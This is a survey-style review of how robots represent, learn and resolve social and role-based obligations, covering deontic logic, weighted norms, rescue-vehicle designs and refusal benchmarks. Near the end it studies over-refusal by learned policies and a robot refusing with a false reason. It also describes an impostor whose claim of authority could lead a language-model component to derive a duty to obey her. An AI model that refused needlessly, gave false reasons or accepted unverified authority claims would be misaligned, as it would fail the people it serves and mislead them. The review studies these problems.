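For talking and walking, Agent 2's intervals are narrower than Agent 1's, but they don't contain the true figure. Because it confused the contexts, it had more data for each room and so was more confident in wrong conclusions. It even formed a view about drinking in the library, using data that could only have come from the boardroom. A care-home robot that was often unsure whether the night shift had begun could similarly mix up the norms for day and night, without a wide interval to show that its conclusions were unreliable. To avoid this, a designer could give little weight to answers the robot gets while unsure of the context. The data format allows this because each source has a weight, which can reflect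 how reliably the robot detected the context.

These runs covered only permissions, so they don't show that the method can learn which requests oblige a robot. They also used explicit judgements as data. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle suggest that a robot could instead count a quiet person in a library as evidence for the duty to be quiet. But what people do is weaker evidence of a norm than what they say is required. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, so the practice is a common preference and not a norm.

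### What a request to a waiter means

Roles also affect what a speaker means. In a search-and-rescue demonstration by Williams, Briggs and colleagues, a man called Jim tells a robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit." This could be an order to fetch one or just information, depending on who is subordinate to whom. If the robot can't tell whether a remark is an instruction or a request for information, it can ask, "Should I…, or would you like to know…?" The system ran in DIARC on a mobile robot.

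The robot stores who *Jim believes* is subordinate, because Jim's intention depends on his beliefs. But whether his order binds the robot depends on who really is subordinate.

Williams, Briggs and colleagues set the intervals on such rules by hand. In *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) learned the intervals from people, using the same algorithm as Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle. They first asked 163 people online what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?", and collected 25 distinct intentions.

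They then brought 37 people into a laboratory and asked them to imagine being a waiter or not, in a restaurant or at a friend's house. Each participant saw two of the four combinations. In each, they read five sentences and ticked every plausible meaning from a list of six. When the listener was a waiter, the results for "Can you get some noodles?" included:

| Meaning | People who ticked it | Learned interval |
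|---|---|---|
| The speaker wants the listener to get them noodles | 84% | [0.57, 0.84] |
| The speaker wants to order noodles from the listener | 62% | [0.45, 0.72] |
| The speaker is asking whether they may have noodles | 27% | [0.19, 0.46] |

A designer has to decide which learned norms a robot should use. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams kept a norm if the centre of its interval was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 115 norms, and one of 0.81 kept only six. Wen and colleagues expect a robot with more norms to need more clarification, presumably because more of its norms would be doubtful or give competing interpretations. But a robot with six norms would have no interpretation for much of what people say.

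The strict threshold also removes most of the sensitivity to roles. All six surviving norms lead to the same conclusion, that the speaker wants the listener to get them noodles. For "Will you get me some noodles?", one surviving norm supports this conclusion in any context, so a second norm for listeners who aren't waiters adds little. Norms that depend on both role and place had only 17 to 20 answers each, which made their intervals wide. The experiment shows how to learn role-sensitive norms, but learning many that a robot could rely on would require a larger sample.

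Even a well-learned norm of this kind only helps the robot work out what the speaker wants. The obligation rules of Briggs and Scheutz start from there. A robot waiter therefore uses its role twice, first to understand that "I need you to get me some noodles" is an order for food, and then to work out that it has a duty to bring it. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams learned norms only for the first step. In 2021, Wen was still adding them to DIARC and planned to test how smoothly the robots dealt with people.

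### What each mistake costs

The score λ gives equal weight to a wrong action and a wrong refusal, and the threshold of 0.1 is the same for every request. In a hospital, the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A robot that fetches the emergency trolley for a visitor wastes a few minutes, but if it fails to fetch it for a nurse, a patient may die. With the medicine cabinet, opening it wrongly may be worse than wrongly refusing to open it.

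A robot that is unsure whether it has a duty can use a standard calculation from decision theory. Let c be the loss from acting when there is no duty, and m the loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting has the lower expected loss if the probability of a duty is above c / (c + m). If the robot has only an interval for this probability, it can act if the lower bound is above the cutoff and decline if the upper bound is below it. If the cutoff lies inside the interval, it should ask.

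To continue the invented example, suppose that failing to fetch the trolley is 19 times as bad as fetching it needlessly, which gives a cutoff of 0.05. Suppose that opening the cabinet wrongly is 9 times as bad as wrongly leaving it shut, which gives 0.9. The intervals from the earlier table then lead to these responses:

| Speaker | Fetch the trolley | Open the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a nurse, [0.48, 0.98] | Act | Ask |
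| Nurse with a checked badge, [0.62, 1] | Act | Ask |
| Probably a visitor, [0.01, 0.26] | Ask | Decline |

The robot now fetches the trolley for a probable nurse without asking. It still asks a question when the nurse with the badge wants the cabinet opened, because it isn't sure there is an emergency. It could set off towards the trolley for the probable visitor and ask on the way, since even a short question takes time in an emergency.

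Asking has other drawbacks. People may tire of a robot that questions every request, and Jackson and Williams found that a clarifying question can suggest that the robot is willing to do something wrong.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless actions to accept to avoid one missed duty. Williams, Briggs and colleagues fixed theirs in the program, whereas Tan and colleagues let the user set the threshold for obeying property norms. In a hospital, the hospital itself seems better placed to set the threshold for each kind of task, because it is responsible for both kinds of mistake. The programmer doesn't know how serious a delay is on a particular ward, and someone who wanted drugs from the cabinet would set the threshold as low as possible.

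## Resolving conflicts between obligations

Suppose a ward robot has two supervisors. Ruth tells it to keep the ward door open, and Omar tells it to keep the door shut. If φ is "the ward door is open", Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 supervisor rule gives the robot, α, both obl(α, φ) and obl(α, ¬φ).

Their goal-adoption rule turns an obligation into a goal unless the robot has permission not to fulfil it. What happens next depends on whether an obligation to do something implies permission to do it:

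- If it doesn't, the robot has no permission to ignore either supervisor, so it adopts both goals. It says "Okay" to Ruth and to Omar, and cannot keep its word to both.
- If it does, Omar's request implies per(α, ¬φ), which excuses the robot from opening the door. Ruth's request implies per(α, φ), which excuses it from shutting the door. The robot adopts neither goal.

The published rules contain no link from obligation to permission, so the 2015 robot would adopt both goals.

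### Why standard deontic logic cannot describe the conflict

In standard deontic logic, axiom D (Oφ → ¬O¬φ) means that anything obligatory is also permitted. Ruth's request gives Oφ, so D implies ¬O¬φ. Omar's request gives O¬φ, which contradicts ¬O¬φ. The logic therefore cannot consistently describe a situation that could arise in any hospital.

Dropping D doesn't solve the problem, because two other principles of the logic remain. Every logical truth is obligatory, and if O(p → q) and Op are both true, so is Oq. Let γ be any statement at all, such as "the robot throws away the medicine". Then:

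1. "If φ, then if ¬φ, then γ" is a logical truth, because φ and ¬φ can't both be true. So O(φ → (¬φ → γ)).
2. Ruth's request gives Oφ, so O(¬φ → γ).
3. Omar's request gives O¬φ, so Oγ.

The robot now has a duty to throw away the medicine. Logicians call this *normative explosion*, where a single conflict makes everything obligatory. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) concludes that a robot needs both a way to decide what to do and a way to stop a conflict from spreading through the rest of its reasoning.

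Directed obligations let the robot owe φ to Ruth and ¬φ to Omar without contradiction, but they don't determine what it should do with the door.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar result with answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program computes every consistent set of conclusions that its rules allow, each called an "answer set". The paper encodes a dilemma from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a man ought to join the French Resistance but also ought to stay home with his aged mother. The program finds one answer set in which he joins and another in which he stays. A similar program for the ward would find one answer set with the door open and one with it shut, and the robot would still have to choose between them.

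### Priorities

The simplest way to choose is to rank the obligations. Kasenberg and Scheutz express this as a principle, where < means "is weaker than":

- Conflict(φ, ψ) ∧ Oφ < Oψ → P¬φ

If two obligations conflict, the agent has permission not to fulfil the weaker one. This principle would fit the 2015 rules well. If Ruth outranks Omar, the robot has permission not to shut the door. That permission cancels Omar's request, and Ruth's request becomes a goal.

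In *Normative KGP (Knowledge, Goals and Plan) Agents*, Sadri, Stathis and Toni describe a software agent that derives obligations from its roles and then ranks them against its own goals. For example, an agent that is the traffic warden for an area and sees a car parked there while on duty must issue a fine at the next moment. Separate rules identify which goals are incompatible, and priority rules determine which of them the agent gives up.

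In their main example, an agent called John has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500. He then gets a £150 parking fine, and he can't afford both. The designer can give John one of several characters:

- A *socially responsible* agent ranks social obligations above personal goals. John pays the fine and looks for a cheaper way to upgrade, such as a new hard disk.
- A *selfish* agent ranks personal goals higher and meets its obligations only when they don't get in the way. John buys the computer.
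- A *socially irresponsible* agent has no social norms in its knowledge base, so John never considers the fine.

These priorities don't help with the ward door, because Ruth's request and Omar's request both create social obligations. The designer would have to add a rule that ranks one supervisor above the other. The framework allows such rules to have conditions, so Omar could rank above Ruth at night.

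The model has a more serious problem when one norm requires an action and another prohibits it. The agent treats this as an inconsistency and keeps its old list of duties, so it would also miss any unrelated duty that arose at the same time, such as answering an alarm. Sadri and colleagues left the implementation to future work.

An agent can give up an obligation temporarily or permanently. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent has to drop some of its conflicting norms permanently. It aims to keep a compatible set with the most important and most relevant ones. That could suit a committee revising a rulebook, but a robot that permanently dropped Omar's request would ignore it even after Ruth had gone home.

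A ranking can also depend on the details of each case. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe an eldercare robot with six possible actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or notifying an overseer, and seven duties, including minimising harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The robot scores each action on each duty, with a positive score if the action satisfies the duty and a negative score if it violates it. It then compares the actions in pairs, using a principle that a program learned from cases on which ethicists agreed, and performs the highest-ranked one. This lets a large benefit to the patient outweigh a small loss of autonomy in one case but not in another.

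### Exceptions

A designer who can foresee a conflict can write its resolution into the rule. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules from English into logic. In their nursing-home example, a robot should open the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

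The translation depends on what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues interpret "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, and not as "φ if and only if not ψ". If Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, she might still attend remotely from Rome. The longer phrase "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" adds what happens in the exceptional case:

- (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

Applying this twice to the curtains gives three separate rules:

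| The user asks and is | The robot's obligation |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains |
| Undressed and not highly distressed | Leave them closed and explain why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open the curtains |

In answer set programming, the rules take four lines, written here with fuller names than Troquard and colleagues use:

```
must_open(Y)      :- asks(X,Y), dressed(X).
must_open(Y)      :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
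must_not_open(Y)  :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
must_explain(X,Y) :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". X is the user, and Y is what X asks the robot to open. If the program contains asks(user, curtains) and distressed(user) but not dressed(user), it derives must_open(curtains).

In this language, "not dressed(X)" is true whenever the program can't prove dressed(X). A robot whose camera has failed therefore treats the user as undressed, which is the cautious assumption. But it also treats the user as calm, so it would leave the curtains closed even if the user were panicking. The designer has to decide for each condition what the robot should assume when it doesn't know.

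Exceptions resolve only conflicts that someone foresaw. The program treats must_open and must_not_open as unrelated, so if one rule required the robot to open the ward door and another forbade it, the program would report both obligations without an error. A designer could add a line that rules out this combination, but the program would then have no answer set. Troquard and colleagues rely on an earlier procedure by Townsend and colleagues, in which ethicists, lawyers and other experts draft a rule, look for conflicts and refine it until they find no more. This procedure works for curtains, where the same few issues come up every morning, but less well for requests, because any two people can ask for incompatible things.

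### Weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead give each norm a weight and have the robot minimise the total weight of its violations. They test this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. They write the robot's norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, "G roomsClean" means that the rooms are clean at every moment from now on. They model the home as a *Markov decision process*, which lists its possible states, the robot's actions in each state and the probability of each outcome.

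| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

At every step, the robot chooses an action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm costs its weight, and each step into the future reduces the cost by 1%:

- total cost = Σ<sub>t</sub> 0.99<sup>t</sup> × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

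The robot follows the policy with the lowest expected cost. With only the cleaning norm, it can't keep the rooms clean at every moment, because a person keeps making messes and its battery runs down. Plain logic would find every policy equally bad. The weighted version cleans for as long as it can and then recharges, since a short suspension costs less than a flat battery. The other three scenarios involve real conflicts:

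| Situation | Cost of the options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps | Waiting: 2.97. Vacuuming: 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass could injure a person whom the robot can't warn | Leaving it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuuming, which damages the robot: 200 | Vacuums |
| Broken glass could injure a person who is on the phone and can be warned | Warning and leaving the glass: 103.96. Vacuuming: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

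The behaviour seems reasonable, but it depends on numbers that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose. In the last scenario, the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, where 0.8 is the chance that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives. Future penalties shrink by 1% per step, so the total penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If they shrank by 0.4% per step, the total would be 250, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

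Weights can also lead a robot to accept a small risk of injuring someone in order to avoid definite damage to itself. If injuring someone has a weight of 40,000, a 0.4% chance of injury counts for 160, which is less than the 200 for damaging the robot. A designer who chose 40,000 as a very large number may not have intended this.

Treating norms as fixed limits avoids such trades. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that looks for the policy that best achieves a robot's mission among those that satisfy its norms. A home-care robot using this method could never violate someone's privacy to be more helpful. But no policy satisfies both Ruth and Omar, so the ward robot would have none to choose from.

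### Keeping a job already accepted

A robot can also settle a conflict by considering what it has already agreed to do. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigned the vehicle one of five victims, and it could come across others on the way. A norm required it to stay out of hazard zones. Every victim had a deadline, so the assigned victim could die if the vehicle took a detour.

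The design that they call *dutiful* rescues an extra victim v from situation s only if three conditions hold:

- Allowed(s, v) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

The rescue must comply with the norm, leave enough time for the assigned victim and lead to a situation s′ with a higher utility score than s. Each design ran on the same 1,000 random maps. These are the results when entering a hazard zone broke the norm but did not slow the vehicle down:

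| Design | What it considers | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Only the assigned task | 100% |
| Utilitarian | The task and extra rescues | 63.3% |
| Deontic | The task and the norm | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | The task, extra rescues and the norm | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | All of these, and whether it can still finish the task | 81.1% |

The dutiful design also saved more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic one, an average of 1.54 against 1.36, so checking that the first job was still possible didn't reduce the number saved.

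The deontic vehicle lost almost a fifth of its assigned victims because it followed the norm, while the amoral vehicle ignored the norm and saved all of them. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't explain why the norm had this effect, but the hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the map, so the deontic vehicle probably left behind the victims inside them. If so, this norm had too high a priority for a rescue vehicle. When hazard zones also slowed the vehicle down, the deontic design did better than the amoral one (81.3% against 72.6%).

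Checking existing commitments helps a robot that has accepted one request and then receives another. This check favours whoever asked first, which is easy to defend between equals but not when the later request is urgent.

### What a robot owes after breaking a duty

Whatever the ward robot does with the door, it fails one supervisor and may then owe that person an explanation. Such an obligation, which arises only because an agent has broken another one, is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) write in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that machine ethics research seems to have overlooked the paradoxes that logicians have found in such cases.

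Suppose a robot must deliver a patient's medicine by six. Let d be "the robot delivers the medicine by six" and c be "the robot calls the nurse":

1. Od: the robot ought to deliver the medicine.
2. O(d → ¬c): it ought to be that if the robot delivers the medicine, it doesn't call the nurse, who is busy.
3. ¬d → Oc: if the robot doesn't deliver the medicine, it ought to call the nurse.
4. ¬d: the robot doesn't deliver the medicine.

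All four can be true together. But in standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply O¬c, while 3 and 4 imply Oc, and axiom D makes these contradictory. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle, which is about a man who ought to help his neighbours and to tell them he is coming.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help. If the designer writes the third one as O(¬d → c), it follows from the first, because whenever the robot delivers the medicine, "if it doesn't, it calls the nurse" is true. By the same reasoning, the robot ought to hide the medicine if it doesn't deliver it. If the designer writes the second sentence as d → O¬c, it follows from the fourth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that formal versions tend to be inconsistent or to fail another requirement, such as keeping the sentences independent of each other.

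One family of solutions adds time to the obligations. Before six, the robot has a duty to deliver the medicine, and after six, it has a duty to call. This works for the medicine example, but Gupta and colleagues repeat an example in which two duties apply at once. It has three rules: there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be a warning sign if there are dogs, and there ought to be no sign if there are none. A household with a dog has a duty to put up a sign while it is breaking the rule against dogs.

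Gupta and colleagues treat each obligation as a constraint on which situations are acceptable, and they drop a constraint once the agent has violated it. In the medicine example, the fact ¬d, meaning the medicine was not delivered, removes the constraint that the robot deliver it. The constraint for undelivered medicine still applies, so the robot calls the nurse in the only answer set.

This gives the right result after the failure, but may not when the robot is planning beforehand. If the program has no information yet on whether the robot will deliver the medicine, it finds two acceptable situations: the robot delivers it and doesn't call, or it fails to deliver it and calls. The program doesn't rank the first above the second, so the robot could skip the delivery and phone the nurse instead. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a preference for fulfilling the original duty.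 Some earlier approaches already include one because they rank situations from better to worse.

To know when to apologise, a robot needs to distinguish exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations, which are easy to confuse. A robot that opens the curtains for a distressed, undressed user is acting on an exception and has done nothing wrong. Calling the nurse about late medicine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the robot has still failed to deliver the medicine. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) covers both. Its example of an exception is that you ought not to kill a dog, but you ought to if it is attacking a child. Its example of a contrary-to-duty obligation is that you ought not to kill anyone, but if you do, you ought to do it gently.

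One agent's failure to meet an obligation can also create a new duty for another agent. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds this pattern in the European Union's AI law. If a body that certifies AI systems fails to meet its obligations, the national authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. Similarly, a hospital robot's failure to deliver medicine could create a duty for the nurse to fetch it, but only if the robot reports the failure.

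### One conflict, four methods

In this invented example, Lee's care team has lent a robot to the maintenance team. The robot is taking Dana's tools to the boiler room when Lee asks it to bring a patient a routine medicine. The medicine will be 20 minutes late if the robot finishes Dana's job first, and the tools will be 30 minutes late if it does Lee's first.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Decision | Explanation the robot could give |
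|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | A ranking: the team that owns the robot comes first | Lee first | "My own team's requests come first." |
| Exceptions | A clause: the care team may recall the robot only in an emergency | Dana first | "I'm on loan until four, and this isn't an emergency." |
| Weights | A cost per minute of delay: 5 for medicine, 1 for tools | Lee first, at a cost of 30 instead of 100 | "A delay to the medicine matters more." |
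| Existing commitments | The deadline and duration of each job | Dana first | "I've accepted a job that I would then finish late." |

The methods give different answers, and each answer would change with different input. If a minute's delay to the medicine were weighted at only 1, the weights would favour Dana. If the clause let Lee recall the robot at any time, the exception would favour Lee. A hospital therefore has to decide what it wants before choosing a method.

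An exception gives the most useful explanation in this case because Lee can check it against the agreement. If the robot explains its choice by weights, Lee may ask why a minute's delay to medicine counts five times as much, and the robot has no answer. Kasenberg and Scheutz left the task of making their robot justify its behaviour to future work, but they expect explicit norms to make this easier.

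Some of the logic programs can produce explanations. Troquard and colleagues' version in Prolog, an older logic-programming language, prints sentences such as "I have the obligation to open curtains". Gupta and colleagues' system builds a tree of the facts and rules behind each result. In one example, Jones returns a borrowed car after the noon deadline because he is ill. The program reports the missed deadline and traces it to his illness. But the program works only with excuses that its designers listed. If Jones were late without a listed excuse, the program would have no answer set and so no explanation.

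The robot should immediately tell whichever team has to wait. This is another contrary-to-duty obligation. Being told may matter more to Dana than the decision itself, because she could then send a colleague to carry the tools.

### The cost of computing an answer

More norms slow every method down, but some more than others. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of "unless" rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case, and the time can grow exponentially in the worst ones. Translating the rules into logic is easy by comparison, since the result is at most quadratically longer than the original. If every condition in the rules is negative (such as "not dressed") and every obligation is positive, a program can find the answer in polynomial time. The curtain rule doesn't meet this restriction, but it is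 small enough for any standard solver to handle.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms. The robot can keep or suspend each norm at every step, so four norms give 16 combinations for each physical action, and 20 give more than a million. If the set of norms is fixed, the robot does most of this computation once, before it starts to act. A robot that receives requests all day would presumably have to repeat it whenever a request added a norm. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say is rarely true in practice.

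The rescue vehicle avoids much of this work by changing its plan only locally. The deontic design compares its next action with the alternatives instead of replanning from the beginning. A robot that looks only one step ahead can miss a conflict that arises later, such as a job that will run past the end of a loan.

### Who may set the priorities

In these systems, different people decide how to resolve conflicts between obligations. Sadri and colleagues let the programmer choose whether an agent is responsible or selfish, while Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights themselves. Liao and colleagues use ethicists' judgements, but only on cases where the ethicists agree. That is sensible for training data, but it leaves out the hard cases, where ethicists disagree. Ethicists can judge whether preventing harm matters more than respecting a patient's wishes, but they have no special authority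 to decide whether the care team's errands come before the maintenance team's.

That decision belongs to whoever has authority over both teams, such as the hospital's management. If nobody does, the teams have to settle it in their agreement. Neither Lee nor Dana should be able to change the ranking during a dispute, because each has an interest in the result. For the same reason, their word alone shouldn't establish a fact that triggers an exception. If the robot accepted anyone's claim of an emergency, people would soon start calling urgent errands emergencies.

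Sometimes no ranking exists, as with Ruth and Omar. The robot can still detect that their requests conflict and tell them both. Ruth may not know that Omar wants the door shut, or why, and she may withdraw her request once she does.

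## Tests of learned policies, language models and role-based explanations

A robot's refusal raises three separate questions: whether the verdict is right, whether the stated reason is true, and how well the person takes it. Suppose a stranger tells a ward robot to bring the medicine trolley to the car park. The robot refuses, saying its battery is low when it is full, and the stranger leaves without complaint. The verdict was right, but the reason was false. If the robot wrongly refused the same request from the ward manager, politely telling her that she had no authority over it, she might still accept this and fetch the trolley herself.

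The verdict is the hardest of the three to test because somebody has to know the right answer in each case, whereas people's reactions can be measured with just a questionnaire.

### Scoring refusals in a simulation

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation with known right answers. A simulated person gives a robot a series of commands. Each command has a true level of risk, but the robot sees only a noisy estimate of it. The robot can comply, refuse in one of four styles, propose a safer alternative, or ask for clarification, which halves the noise in its estimate.

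A refusal counts as justified if the true risk is above a threshold, τ:

- τ = τ<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>(1 − trust) + c<sub>2</sub>(1 − mood), kept between 0 and 1

The starting value τ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> depend on the simulated person's character. The right answer therefore depends partly on how the person feels. Suppose c<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 and the person is in a perfect mood. If their trust in the robot falls from 1 to 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the robot should now obey a command with a risk of 0.6, which it should have refused before. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that a higher threshold makes refusal more likely, but it makes refusal less likely if the robot refuses whenever the risk is above the threshold. Either way, it is odd that the right answer can change while the danger stays the same.

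The model does not include role or authority. The robot observes the estimated risk, the threshold, the person's trust and emotional state, and a description of their character, such as how impatient they are. It does not observe the speaker's position or team, or its own current post. Going with a care-home resident to their room carries little risk, so the benchmark would count a refusal as unjustified even if the robot's job was to stay in the common area.

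The benchmark compares simple rules with policies that a robot learns by trial and error. These are three of the results over 100 episodes:

| Policy | Risky commands that the robot obeyed with harmful results | Refusals per episode | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 70.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse above a fixed level of estimated risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.75 |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 0.75 |

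The learned policy did far less harm than the fixed rule but was no better overall at identifying the commands it should refuse. Both had the same F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if most refusals are justified and the robot refuses most of the commands it should. The learned policy refused almost twice as often, but only 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91% for the rule.

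Some of the extra safety probably came from clarifying questions and alternative proposals, which avoid the danger without counting as refusals. In a separate comparison, removing these two options cut a learned policy's F1 from 0.81 to 0.46 and raised its harm rate from 1.7% to 5%.

The harm rate also omits cases where the robot obeyed a risky command and no harm followed. A robot that obeyed every risky command would have a harm rate of only about 20% if one in five of those commands led to harm.

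Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four kinds of policy and then tested them with unfamiliar simulated people and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. Harm rates rose from 1.3–1.9% to 8.3–11.4%. The lowest rates, 1.3% and 8.3%, came from the policy with "action masking", which removes the option to comply when the risk is high. These rates conflict with the abstract's claim that masking eliminates unsafe compliance. This policy also refused twice as often under the harder conditions.

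The trust scores also come from the simulation. Kuzmenko and Shvai set a balanced level of trust at about 0.7, because people can trust a robot too much as well as too little. Under familiar conditions, all four policies scored at least 0.94, which is too much trust by that standard.

To set some of the simulation's social parameters, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to rate written scenes. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot lifts it, refuses out of concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly. Across ten such scenes, average trust was 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Every request was clearly dangerous, so the ratings do not show how people react to a robot that refuses without good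 reason. The scene mentions the supervisor's rank, but the simulation does not represent it.

### Testing whether the speaker is entitled to ask

A test of role obligations would have to change who is asking while keeping the words and the danger the same. In the invented loan example, Dana asks a borrowed care robot to take her tools to the boiler room. Her words can stay the same while the loan, the hour or her employer changes. A robot that judged only her words would give the same verdict every time, although the cases require three different verdicts. Kuzmenko and Shvai's benchmark couldn't expose this mistake, because the risk of carrying the tools never changes.

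The test should also include versions of each request that are reworded or contain irrelevant details. A robot that gives the right verdict for "Could you take these down?" and the wrong one for "These need to go down" has not applied the loan agreement reliably. The right verdicts follow from the agreement and the hospital's rules, so the people who wrote those rules could work them out before testing any robot.

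### Letting a language model decide or only supply facts

A language model could judge Dana's request by itself. It could also help a logical reasoner, for example by translating the hospital's rules into logic, proposing a plan whose steps the reasoner checks, or supplying facts.

A verdict can depend on several facts, so small error rates add up. In a simulated home, Hashimoto and colleagues' system correctly identified an object's owners 98.8% of the time. If a model got each of the seven facts in the loan example right that often and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right about 92% of the time. Facts about authority may be harder to establish than facts about ownership, since a robot can watch someone use a cup but may never see a manager appoint a deputy.

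A language model may also fail to make good use of a relationship that someone describes to it. *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested whether language models could detect conflict in messages between people in close relationships, and the models struggled to use the backstories they received. The test covered partners, relatives and friends, not people who give orders, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason to check whether a model's verdict changes when the speaker's role does.

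Suppose a woman tells the care robot, "I'm covering for Lee this afternoon. Take these boxes to the loading bay." If a language model decides alone, it reads the request and the rules and answers "accept" or "refuse". In a combined system, the model might instead produce these facts for the reasoner:

- asks(woman, robot, boxesAtLoadingBay)
- claims(woman, deputyOf(woman, Lee))

The rule about deputies requires deputyOf(woman, Lee), and the system could be set to accept that fact only from the staff rota. Her claim would then give the robot a reason to check the rota but would not create a duty. For this to work, the model must record "she says she is the deputy" separately from "she is the deputy". If she were an impostor and the model recorded her claim as fact, the reasoner would validly derive a duty to obey her. Logic alone didn't protect the 2015 robot on the desk, which accepted a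 person's promise to catch it.

A language model that decides alone can also be misled by such claims, because its decision depends on the woman's words as well as all the other text it has processed. A designer can instruct it to distrust claims of authority, but would have to test whether it follows that instruction when the story is detailed or urgent.

The language model has the advantage in cases that no rule covers. If a fire alarm sounds and a stranger asks the robot to move out of a doorway, a model with general knowledge may identify why the robot should move. A reasoner whose rules cover only supervisors and loans would derive no duty to move. Using the model only to supply facts keeps some of this flexibility, since it could still classify an unfamiliar object or an unusual job. But its classification can then determine the verdict, as when the hospital has to decide whether moving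 tools counts as a carrying job.

The reasoner is more consistent because it gives the same verdict whenever it has the same facts and rules. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan argues that large models trained on broad data are excellent predictors for well-defined tasks but may make arbitrary decisions in truly novel situations. He proposes combining logical reasoning about a task as a whole with probabilistic reasoning about the details, and using learned networks as one tool among several. For teamwork with unfamiliar partners, he reports that this approach outperformed leading methods while using 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand. That result shows how well agents cooperate, but not whether they recognise what they owe each other. A combined system can still be inconsistent if its language model extracts different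 facts from two versions of the same request.

The reasoner can also show which facts and rules produced its verdict. A language model can write a convincing explanation after it answers, but the explanation may not describe what determined the answer. The hospital could test this by changing the fact cited in the explanation. If the explanation for a refusal is that the loan had expired, the model should accept the same request when the loan is still valid.

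Translating rules carries a different risk. If a model mistranslates "The robot may not follow visitors" as freedom to stay behind, when the hospital meant a prohibition, the error affects every later request from a visitor. But the hospital writes the rule only once, so a manager can check the translation and some sample verdicts before the robot uses it, which nobody can do for every fact the robot picks up during a shift.

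The combined design seems better for requests that depend on authority. A designer could let the language model raise objections that the rules missed, but let only approved records establish that someone has power over the robot. A mistaken objection might still delay urgent medicine, so a person on the ward should be able to review it quickly.

### The case against text without moral representations

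In 2020, before language models were good enough to be candidates for this work, the roboticists Williams and colleagues argued against using them to generate what robots say. They focused on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and called its method "fabrication by imitation" because OpenAI trained it to predict text regardless of whether the text was true. They compared its output to "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, which is speech meant to convince people without regard for whether it is true.

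They accepted that imitation might work for a restaurant's customer-service program, because diners ask a narrow range of questions, the answers seldom change, and a wrong one at worst annoys a customer. But a wrong answer about medicine can kill a patient. They went further and argued that *every* setting is potentially safety-critical for a robot that talks, because robots can be persuasive and may accidentally weaken people's moral norms.

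Briggs and colleagues repeated the argument in 2021 about GPT-3 and warned against purely neural text generation in any interaction between people and robots. They also argued that a system which learns how to act from examples, without representing any principles, cannot justify its decisions by citing principles.

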